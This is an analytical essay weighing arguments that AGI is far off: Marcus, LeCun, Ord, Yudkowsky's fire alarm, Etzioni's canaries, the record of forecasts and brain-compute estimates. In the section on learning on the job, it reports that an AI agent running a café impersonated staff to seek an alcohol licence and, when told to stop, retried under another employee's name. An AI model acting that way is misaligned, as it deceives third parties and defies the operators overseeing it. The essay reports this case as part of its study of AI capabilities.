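Marcus has been unusually willing to say what would count against him. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Marcus loses if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Four are things one might expect an ordinary adult to do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Two others, writing sound legal briefs and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need an expert. The remaining four are at the limit of human ability: a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay, a Nobel-caliber discovery, and the translation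 of published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Judges have not yet ruled on the bet. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 suggest that the last task is within reach, and the ARC-AGI-3 result is a partial success at learning new games. But a system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the four hardest. AI could therefore match most people at most intellectual work and Marcus could still win, so a win for him would not show that AGI was far off. Both men agree that a loss for him would be strong evidence of generality.

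Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better than his complaint about scaling. Leading models still guess when they do not know the answer. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), Marcus conceded that one could argue things were improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested.

None of this leads Marcus to think superintelligence is impossible. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected a former Anthropic employee's warning on television that humanity might not survive another five years. But he wrote that the claim that machines are superintelligent was "not true yet, though presumably true eventually".

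### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks language models learn from the wrong material. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers them a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model learns to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions, so it can plan by comparing the likely results of different choices.

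*“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, gives the arithmetic behind LeCun's view. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which at three bytes each is about 60 terabytes of text. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years of life, and vision supplies the brain with about 2 megabytes a second, or roughly 100 terabytes in all. A four-year-old has therefore taken in at least as much data as a leading model, almost none of it as text. LeCun concludes that a system can write code and answer questions fluently without understanding how objects behave, and that more text may not fix this.

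The comparison is weaker than it looks. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those terabytes are redundant, whereas text is a condensed record of what people thought worth noting. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of the visual data and are as intelligent as anyone else, although they do learn from touch, sound and movement.

The evidence from machines is mixed. The robot models that failed with four blocks are variants of language models, so their failure fits LeCun's view as well as it fits Marcus's. But AGI concerns intellectual tasks, and a poor grasp of the physical world would rule it out only if those tasks required a good one. A language model that did nearly all office and scientific work would show that they don't. No model has done this, though the past year's results suggest that one could. Agents became useful to programmers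 in late 2025 without any progress on world models that Wiblin could see, and language models also produced the proofs and physics calculations of 2026.

LeCun's position also gives little reason to expect a long wait for AGI, because he is trying to build the system he thinks will succeed. If AMI Labs does well, he will have been right about language models and AGI may come sooner. Forlini (2026) reported in October 2026, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that this prospect does not alarm him. The failure of language models would not make their successors safe, so his confidence needs some other support, such as a reason to think that world models will be easy to control.

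### Learning on the job

A language model largely stops learning when its training ends. It can use what the user tells it within a session, and the software around it can save notes for the next one, but the network itself stays the same. Unlike an employee, who remembers the job from one day to the next, the model has to relearn it from notes each session.

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a series of interviews that made this a leading argument for longer timelines. As 80,000 Hours summarizes them, AI would not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually, or gained some other major design improvement.

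That prediction soon looked too strong. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying the new coding agents, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. By then, tens of thousands of programmers were handing substantial projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin found no advance in continual learning that explained the change. The best explanation he knew of was that more data, more computing power and reinforcement learning had made each step more reliable.

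Small gains of this kind matter a great deal in long tasks. An agent that cannot recover from its mistakes and gets 99 percent of steps right will finish a hundred-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it will finish about 90 percent of the time.

A more modest claim, that AI cannot take over a whole job unless it can learn from doing it, remains open. The company Andon Labs has come closest to testing this, by putting AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. By July 2026 the café's agent had hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied for permission to seat customers outside, using a floor plan it had made up. It sometimes failed to order food in time, and it impersonated a member of Andon's staff to apply for an alcohol licence. When its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The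 café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.

It is hard to know what caused these losses. Most new cafés run by people also close, and rents in San Francisco are very high. Wiblin thinks the shop struggled mainly because the agent gave almost no thought to long-term strategy, a failing that may have little to do with memory. A clearer test would be to keep an agent in one post for six months without retraining it and see whether it got much better at the job. Neither business has yet provided such a result.

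Notes and longer sessions may also turn out to be enough to make up for AI's limited learning and memory. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists this limit as one reason AGI might come later than expected, if improvised notes cannot compensate for it. It still gives a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Someone can therefore take the limit seriously and still expect AGI within a decade.

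### Ord's reasons for expecting a longer wait

In an interview recorded in July 2026 and published in August, Toby Ord gave 2038 as his middle estimate for transformative AI. He means AI that is capable of taking over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress, which is a higher bar than AGI. He also explained why AGI itself could be more than a decade away, though he does not claim that the present method has failed.

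One reason is that benchmarks measure AI's progress but not how much further it has to go. Models have repeatedly gone from failing a test to scoring nearly perfectly on it, and people have then noticed an ability that the test left out. There might be one more such ability to master, or ten. Ord says that even if METR's time horizon keeps growing on trend, nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI.

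How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the tasks test the right abilities. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, and a forty-year career in a little over three years. A sceptic who argues only that the tasks must be as long as a career, rather than a year, would therefore push the date back by less than two years. Ord's point is much stronger if general intelligence needs abilities that such tasks do not require, however long they are.

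Ord suspects that recent AI progress is narrow, because the leaps have come mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. He says an AI that learned to run a café by the same trial and error would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. It would be evidence against this view if training on checkable problems also made models good at work that a computer can't check. Wiblin found no published measure of how large such spillovers are.

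Indirect evidence suggests that models are getting better at messier work but still do it badly. In OpenAI's GDPval, models do well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, including real estate and personal finance. In September 2025 the best models beat the professionals about 40 percent of the time. By July 2026 graders preferred the professional's answer to the best model's less than 5 percent of the time, although the graders in the later comparison were AI systems. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Typical results rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. AA-Briefcase gives models a month's worth of office work with thousands of disorganized files, and the best model met every requirement in only about 3 percent of tasks.

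Ord also thinks AGI may need new ideas of a kind that AI has not produced. Mathematicians prove theorems, but they also decide which questions are interesting, and a few invent whole fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. In July, Ord saw no sign that AI could do this.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later and may bear on this part of Ord's case. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that such problems are prized partly because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians are still studying the proof. If they find a new theory in it that came from Claude, this part of Ord's case will be much weaker. Even then, as Understanding AI suggests, models might be able to solve the hardest problems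 in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Ord also argues that a very intelligent system would still need time to gain experience. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate, who could enter any profession but would start at the bottom. Running Apple takes knowledge of the company, relationships, and experience of events that come once a decade, and even many copies of an AI cannot experience events that have not happened yet. Ord estimates that this could add a delay of six months to twenty years, depending on the job. The delay applies more to economic effects than to danger, since a system could do serious harm without being ready to run Apple.

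Ord adds that the computing power used for AI cannot keep growing at its recent rate, a claim nobody can check for some years. He does not think any of these reasons justifies waiting. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he favors a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Doubts about speed and scale

One can accept all the results of 2026 and still doubt what many people in AI safety expect to happen next. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes their expectation that within a few years AI will automate most AI research and quickly reach superintelligence, which will transform the world very soon afterwards, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams points out that each of these claims combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go.

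He calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism", and his doubts are about speed and scale. A responsible sceptic in his sense does not describe current models as fancy autocomplete, deny what they plainly can do, confidently predict that progress is about to stall, or suppose that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy.

Part of the case rests on the general principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Few claims are more extraordinary than the claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history will begin within a few years. Williams admits that this kind of caution has a poor record on AI's abilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. One miss proves little, since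 events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about one time in 43. But Williams also notes that a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects very rapid progress, has proved surprisingly accurate.

Williams then explains why the sceptical arguments should reassure people less than they might hope. He knows of none that is decisive. A good argument might lower someone's estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 40 percent to 10 percent, but a government would still have to plan for the 10 percent. Even the best arguments don't dispute that AI is heading toward self-improvement, superintelligence and social change. If they succeed, they show that the self-improvement will be slower, the superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the social change more gradual.

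This describes Ord's position well, but Marcus's and LeCun's less well, because they deny that language models alone lead to general intelligence. However, Marcus still expects superintelligence eventually, and LeCun is working on what he regards as a better way to reach human-level AI.

A sharp and lasting acceleration as AI took over AI research would count against Williams's doubts, and one may already have begun. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably mainly because of AI. If progress continued at that rate, ten years of it would take about five. The people Williams disagrees with expect the rate to keep rising, and a single doubling can't show whether it will.

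### Which of these claims would support delay

Current AI systems cannot keep a café supplied with food, so it is fair to say that they are not yet general. But this supports delaying action on AI risk only if there is other evidence that the remaining gap will take a long time to close. AI systems can also do harm because their abilities are limited. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus wants more regulation now, even though he is firmly convinced that AGI is not close.

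If language models cannot reach AGI, that would rule out one route to it. This would support delaying action if every other route would take a long time, but neither Marcus nor LeCun has shown that. AI companies already have the money, computers and staff to pursue a new method once somebody finds one, so the change could come with little notice. The claim matters more for deciding which safety work to do, because techniques that apply only to language models might be useless for whatever replaced them.

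Of these claims, only "It will get there slowly" is about dates, so only it supports delay directly. How much delay it supports depends on how slow progress will be and how sure anyone can be of that. Ord's middle estimate is twelve years from now, within the range of 10 to 20 years that people used to give as a reason to start preparing immediately. To justify waiting, a sceptic would need good grounds for ruling out an earlier arrival, and neither Ord nor Williams claims to have them.

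## What a lack of visible progress tells us

Few people can now deny that AI has done impressive things, but many still argue that AGI must be a long way off because AI agents cannot yet do things like run a café at a profit or choose a good research question. Like the second premise, this argument is only as good as its assumption about what AI would look like if AGI were near.

### How much absence counts

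Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AGI is near (less than ten years away). They also think there is a 50 percent chance that AI would look unimpressive if AGI were near, and a 90 percent chance if it were far off. These numbers are invented, but the method works with other numbers.

Picture 1,000 possible worlds that fit these beliefs. AGI is near in 100 of them, and AI looks unimpressive in 50 of those. AGI is far off in the other 900, and AI looks unimpressive in 810 of those. A person who sees unimpressive AI must be in one of these 860 worlds, and AGI is near in 50 of them, or about 6 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

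P(near | unimpressive) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.06

A person who sees impressive AI must be in one of the remaining 140 worlds. AGI is near in 50 of those, so the chance rises to about 36 percent.

A lack of visible progress is therefore some evidence that AGI is far off, but in this example it only lowers the chance that AGI is near from 10 percent to 6. To get below 1 percent, the person would have to be at least about 92 percent sure that if AGI were near, AI would already look impressive.

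Anyone who takes comfort from a lack of progress also has to worry more when progress appears. A sceptic can avoid worrying more about a particular achievement by arguing that it was equally likely whether AGI was near or far. Many people came to think this about chess after Deep Blue won. But if they were right, the defeats of earlier chess programs were never a reason to think AGI was far off.

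Sometimes a lack of progress doesn't change how much longer we should expect to wait. Suppose AGI needs one missing idea, and each year there is a one in twenty chance that somebody has it. The average wait is twenty years, and after ten years without success, the average remaining wait is still twenty years. But in practice nobody knows the yearly chance, and a long run of failures is a reason to think it is low.

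Much of the disagreement is about two numbers in the example: how often AI would look unimpressive if AGI were near, and how often it would look impressive if AGI were far off.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that AGI could seem decades away until it was very close. He was answering people who wanted to put off safety work until some event showed that AGI was coming.

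The essay opens with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. The usual explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees only calm people.

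Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks this works even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI. There would be signs, but people could always argue about what they meant.

One of his reasons is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. People further from the work were even less able to foresee these breakthroughs. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most experts can judge only from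 what they know themselves.

Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old neural network results had to be before a single graduate student could reproduce any of them in a week. The most common answer was five years. But work at the frontier keeps feeling hard, because leading researchers are paid to work on problems a student couldn't solve in a week.

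At one conference, most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that no program would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50 and 60 percent. Yudkowsky thought people who struggled to name something AI could not do within two years had no basis for confidence about the next fifty.

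In a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading conferences in 2015, two nearly identical questions produced very different forecasts. Some researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance of this within 44 years. Others estimated when machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was 121 years. The survey's design may explain part of the gap, since the second group had first given dates for several particular jobs and may have felt that the last date should be much later.

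The final part of the argument is that achievements don't settle the matter, because people are often wrong about which tasks need general intelligence. AI will tend to first master impressive tasks that have an unexpected shortcut, as chess did, so a sceptic can always say that the task was easier than it looked. Leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it, or once AI struck them as smart in conversation, but Yudkowsky thought that AGI might already exist by then.

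The examples of Wright and Fermi show that experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but two striking cases can't show how often this happens. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, but he claims that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. If he is right, AI would look unimpressive nearly as often when AGI was near as when it was far off. If we change the 50 percent in the example to 80, a lack of progress lowers the chance that AGI is near only from 10 percent to 9, which gives the second premise almost no support.

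The history of fission also shows that people can act without an agreed sign that a danger is near. In August 1939, the year of Fermi's doubts, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. The physicist Leo Szilard had written most of the letter.

### Whether people need an alarm

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but not with its account of fire alarms. Grace (2021) points out that people often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing too. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all of them from the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She thinks alarms mostly help in more ordinary ways, such as by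 waking people or by leading someone in authority to order everyone out.

Grace describes a more gradual process. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but rarely stops it. In two past cases, people acted without needing an event that convinced everybody at once. Worries about recombinant DNA experiments began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition from colleagues, until they led to the Asilomar conference. A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have set off national bans on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but smaller groups were already worried and investigating.

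Grace doesn't think the lack of an alarm is a reason for someone unconvinced by the evidence to rush to act. She advises people to follow the evidence as it accumulates, and to allow for the likelihood that they and everyone around them are downplaying it.

Events since 2021 have given some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent. It counts all of them as achieved, yet none produced general agreement that AGI was near, as Yudkowsky predicted. It also notes that the release of ChatGPT raised public awareness and that work on AI safety then increased. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, with faster growth after a July incident involving Hugging Face,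 a site that hosts AI models. These increases look more like Grace's gradual process.

A gradual response is enough only if it stays ahead of the technology, and Grace is not sure it will. The bans on ozone-depleting chemicals came while the damage was still slow, whereas METR's doubling time for AI is now under four months.

### Etzioni's warning signs

Oren Etzioni argued in 2016 that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. In 2020 he named four developments that would change his mind, and called them canaries, after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. He thought that until these developments began to appear, Ng was entirely right to compare the problem to overpopulation on Mars. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces his 2020 article with a critic's replies.

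Substantive conversation on a rich topic is the clearest of Etzioni's warning signs to have appeared since. He told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa didn't know. His question was a version of a Winograd schema, a test on which OpenAI's GPT-2 had recently raised the best score for language models from 63 to 71 percent, compared with about 92 percent for people. The panellist's doubt that programs would soon reach 80 percent therefore still looked reasonable. But ChatGPT could hold long conversations on difficult subjects less than three years after Etzioni's article.

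Etzioni thought that a machine passing the full Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell it from a person, would be more than a warning, because it would mean that human-level AI had already arrived. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, for the person 73 percent of the time. Few people concluded that human-level AI had arrived. Five minutes is short, but the muted response is also an example of what Yudkowsky described.

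Self-driving cars were another canary. Etzioni said it would count as dead only when cars drove as well as people, including in unusual situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and the company's figures show that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But the cars work only in areas Waymo has prepared for, and remote staff advise them when they get stuck. A licensed driver can drive in an unfamiliar town without either kind of help, so Waymo has at most come close to meeting Etzioni's standard.

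He also named AI doctors. Software could already read some medical images better than specialists, but a doctor also has to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. In a Google study published in 2025, actors playing patients held text conversations with either a language model or a primary care physician. The model's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated its consultations higher on most measures. The study tested interviewing and reasoning, but not physical examinations or responsibility for a patient over months.

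The remaining canary has not collapsed, but it is closer to collapsing than it was. Etzioni wrote that people identify and frame their own learning problems, as when a learner driver decides to work on parallel parking, and that machines could not come close to doing this. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 58 percent of analytical assignments but still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. The critic, who was worried about AGI, also expected machines to lack this ability through the 2020s.

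Etzioni deserves credit for naming his signs early enough for others to check them. The weak point is his claim that once a sign appeared there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic replied that, by Etzioni's own account, AGI would not be far off by then, and preparing for it might take many years. He compared the plan to withholding money for pandemic preparation until a local epidemic starts to spread. Within seven years of the article, one of the four signs had clearly appeared and two others had partly, while methods for controlling AI remain unreliable.

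Etzioni chose his signs largely by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more systematic method, in which researchers ask a range of experts what milestones they expect and map how each depends on the others. A milestone that many others depend on makes a better warning sign than one that is merely impressive. The method would help people decide what to watch, but it would still rely on experts' guesses about a technology that nobody has built.

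### Predictions that came too early

Experts have also expected progress sooner than it came. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 theorems from a standard work of mathematical logic. Two of its creators, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Chess took 39 years, and the theorem took longer. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

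Disappointment led to two long slumps, now known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI researchers had failed to deliver what they promised, and Britain cut most of its university funding for AI. American agencies also cut back. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which applied rules that programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases that the rules didn't cover, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed later in the decade.

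In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and predictions current in 2012 were much like those that had already failed. A date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest people, but the forecaster may never have to explain a mistake because it is so far off.

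Companies have continued to predict progress too early. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks describes Elon Musk's 2019 prediction that Tesla would have a million self-driving cars on the road in 2020. Driverless cars did arrive, but later and in much smaller numbers.

The Logic Theorist impressed well-informed people seventy years ago, when AGI was far off, so the example's 10 percent chance of AI looking impressive when AGI isn't near is probably too low. If that chance is 30 percent, impressive results raise the probability that AGI is near from 10 percent to about 16 percent, not 36. But this change also weakens the argument for waiting. If AI often impresses people when AGI is far off, a lack of impressive results is weaker evidence that AGI is far off, and in this example it lowers the probability that AGI is near only to about 7 percent.

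Armstrong and Sotala's results are a good reason to distrust anyone who says AGI is twenty years away, and equally any expert who says it is a century away.

### How recent forecasts have turned out

Since 2021 forecasters have made more precise predictions about AI, and the deadlines for many of those predictions have passed. The largest set comes from the 2022 tournament that Williams cites. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' forecasts with what happened.

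The experts gave the gold medal 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated language models' scores on three other tests:

| Test | Experts' probability for the actual result | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

All four mistakes stem from the same improvement in language models, so they are not independent. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain them either, since the same people expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across the 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that current trends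 would continue.

Daniel Kokotajlo did much better with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. Of these, 19 were entirely correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct and 7 were wrong. Only 2 of the 19 predictions for 2022 and 2023 were wrong, compared with 5 of the 16 for 2024. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), the journalist Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo that year, calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

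Some of the misses were only about dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than he expected. The rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda had not happened. There is also a selection effect, because many people write about the future of AI, and readers remember a scenario from 2021 partly because its predictions turned out well.

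Ajeya Cotra of METR first underestimated AI progress in 2026 and then, so far, has overestimated it. In January, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already half her central forecast, and the model could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. That month, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, which is well above her January forecast and well below her March one, although a newer model could still reach 100 hours by the end of December.

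In January, Cotra also set ten concrete challenges for AI to meet in 2026. She gave five of them an 80 percent chance and five harder ones a 20 percent chance. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game at about the speed of a ten-year-old and got a perfect score at the year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, though it wrote them up poorly. It was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra could not find a clear case of it organizing a child's birthday party. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

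Whether AI progress is behind or ahead of Kokotajlo's more famous scenario, *AI 2027*, depends heavily on what one measures. Naam calculates that the original version overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do reliably. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the world several months ahead of the scenario, because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Naam notes that two economists attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs, and leave open how much came from AI.

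Forecasters have thus often underestimated what AI can do in tests and on well-specified problems, and several were too optimistic about how soon it would do messy, everyday work. Neither pattern supports the second premise. The tournament's superforecasters had doubts about a gold medal, but that did not mean one was far off, since it came within three years.

Predicting AI capabilities accurately does not show that someone is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. So neither superforecasters who think the risk is low nor people who foresaw the rise of language models and think it is high can cite their record as proof. None of the results so far tests whether people would lose control of a very capable system. That depends on what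 goals the system would have and whether people could correct it, which a forecaster could misjudge even after predicting every benchmark correctly.

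## Effort and computing power as reasons to expect progress

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple rule that current trends would continue. The usual reply to the second premise relies on a similar assumption about the inputs to AI research. Many people are working toward general intelligence and computing power keeps growing, so AGI may be closer than AI's visible achievements suggest.

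This argument assumes that more people and more computing power tend to produce general intelligence, but a field could put both into a method that never produces it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has stated this assumption more boldly than most. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes his claim that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If that is right, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence.

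The essay objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Tests produce scores, but a ten-point gap at the bottom of a scale need not mean the same as one at the top. This is a good reason not to extend a trend line to a point marked "AGI". The objection applies less strongly to the weaker claim that more resources usually give models new abilities, in no fixed order. The record since 2022 supports this weaker claim, but the claim doesn't specify which resources matter or how long they can keep growing.

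### The people trying to build AGI

In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched published material for every project trying to build AGI. He found 45 in 30 countries, most of them small or medium-sized. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain. When McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020, they found 72 projects in 37 countries, though some of the increase may have come from a more thorough search.

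A count like this gives a professor with two students the same weight as DeepMind. It would be even less informative now, because so much of the effort is in a few companies. OpenAI states in its charter that its purpose is AGI, which it defines as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

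Developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars, but spending that much does not guarantee success. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that only five companies have been able to spend that much, and that three of them have had little success. It attributes Meta's failure to produce a leading general-purpose model to infighting and turnover among managers.

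The source of funding has also changed. During the AI winters, researchers depended on government agencies that could lose patience, whereas today's companies have customers who pay for systems well short of AGI. The companies spend much of this revenue on more computers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

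### Comparing computers with brains

Early attempts to predict from computing power when machines would match human intelligence used the brain as the target. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and motion. Engineers knew how to imitate this work, and a program needed about a billion instructions a second to match it. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that it does the equivalent of 10^14 instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

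The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a higher estimate the same year by counting connections. He assumed the brain has 10^11 neurons with about 5,000 connections each, and that each connection carries about 100 signals a second of 5 bits each. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 10^17 operations a second. Bostrom argued that superintelligence would probably arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

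Hardware reached the predicted speeds roughly on schedule. A supercomputer passed 10^17 operations a second in 2018, and a single leading AI chip now exceeds Moravec's figure. But a fast computer does nothing intelligent until somebody programs or trains it, and neither estimate included the time that would take.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to fill this gap by estimating the computing power needed to train a transformative system, which is far more than the power needed to run one.

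1. Estimate how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra made six comparisons with biology and gave each a weight. The lowest was the computation one brain does while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, that is 10^24 operations. The highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41. Most of the weight went to comparisons in between, which assumed a network about as powerful as a brain and extrapolated how much training such a network would need.
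2. Lower the requirement each year as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
3. Estimate how much computation a developer could buy each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
4. For each year, add up the weight of the estimates that a developer could by then afford.

The result was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Two years later she moved the date forward to about 2040.

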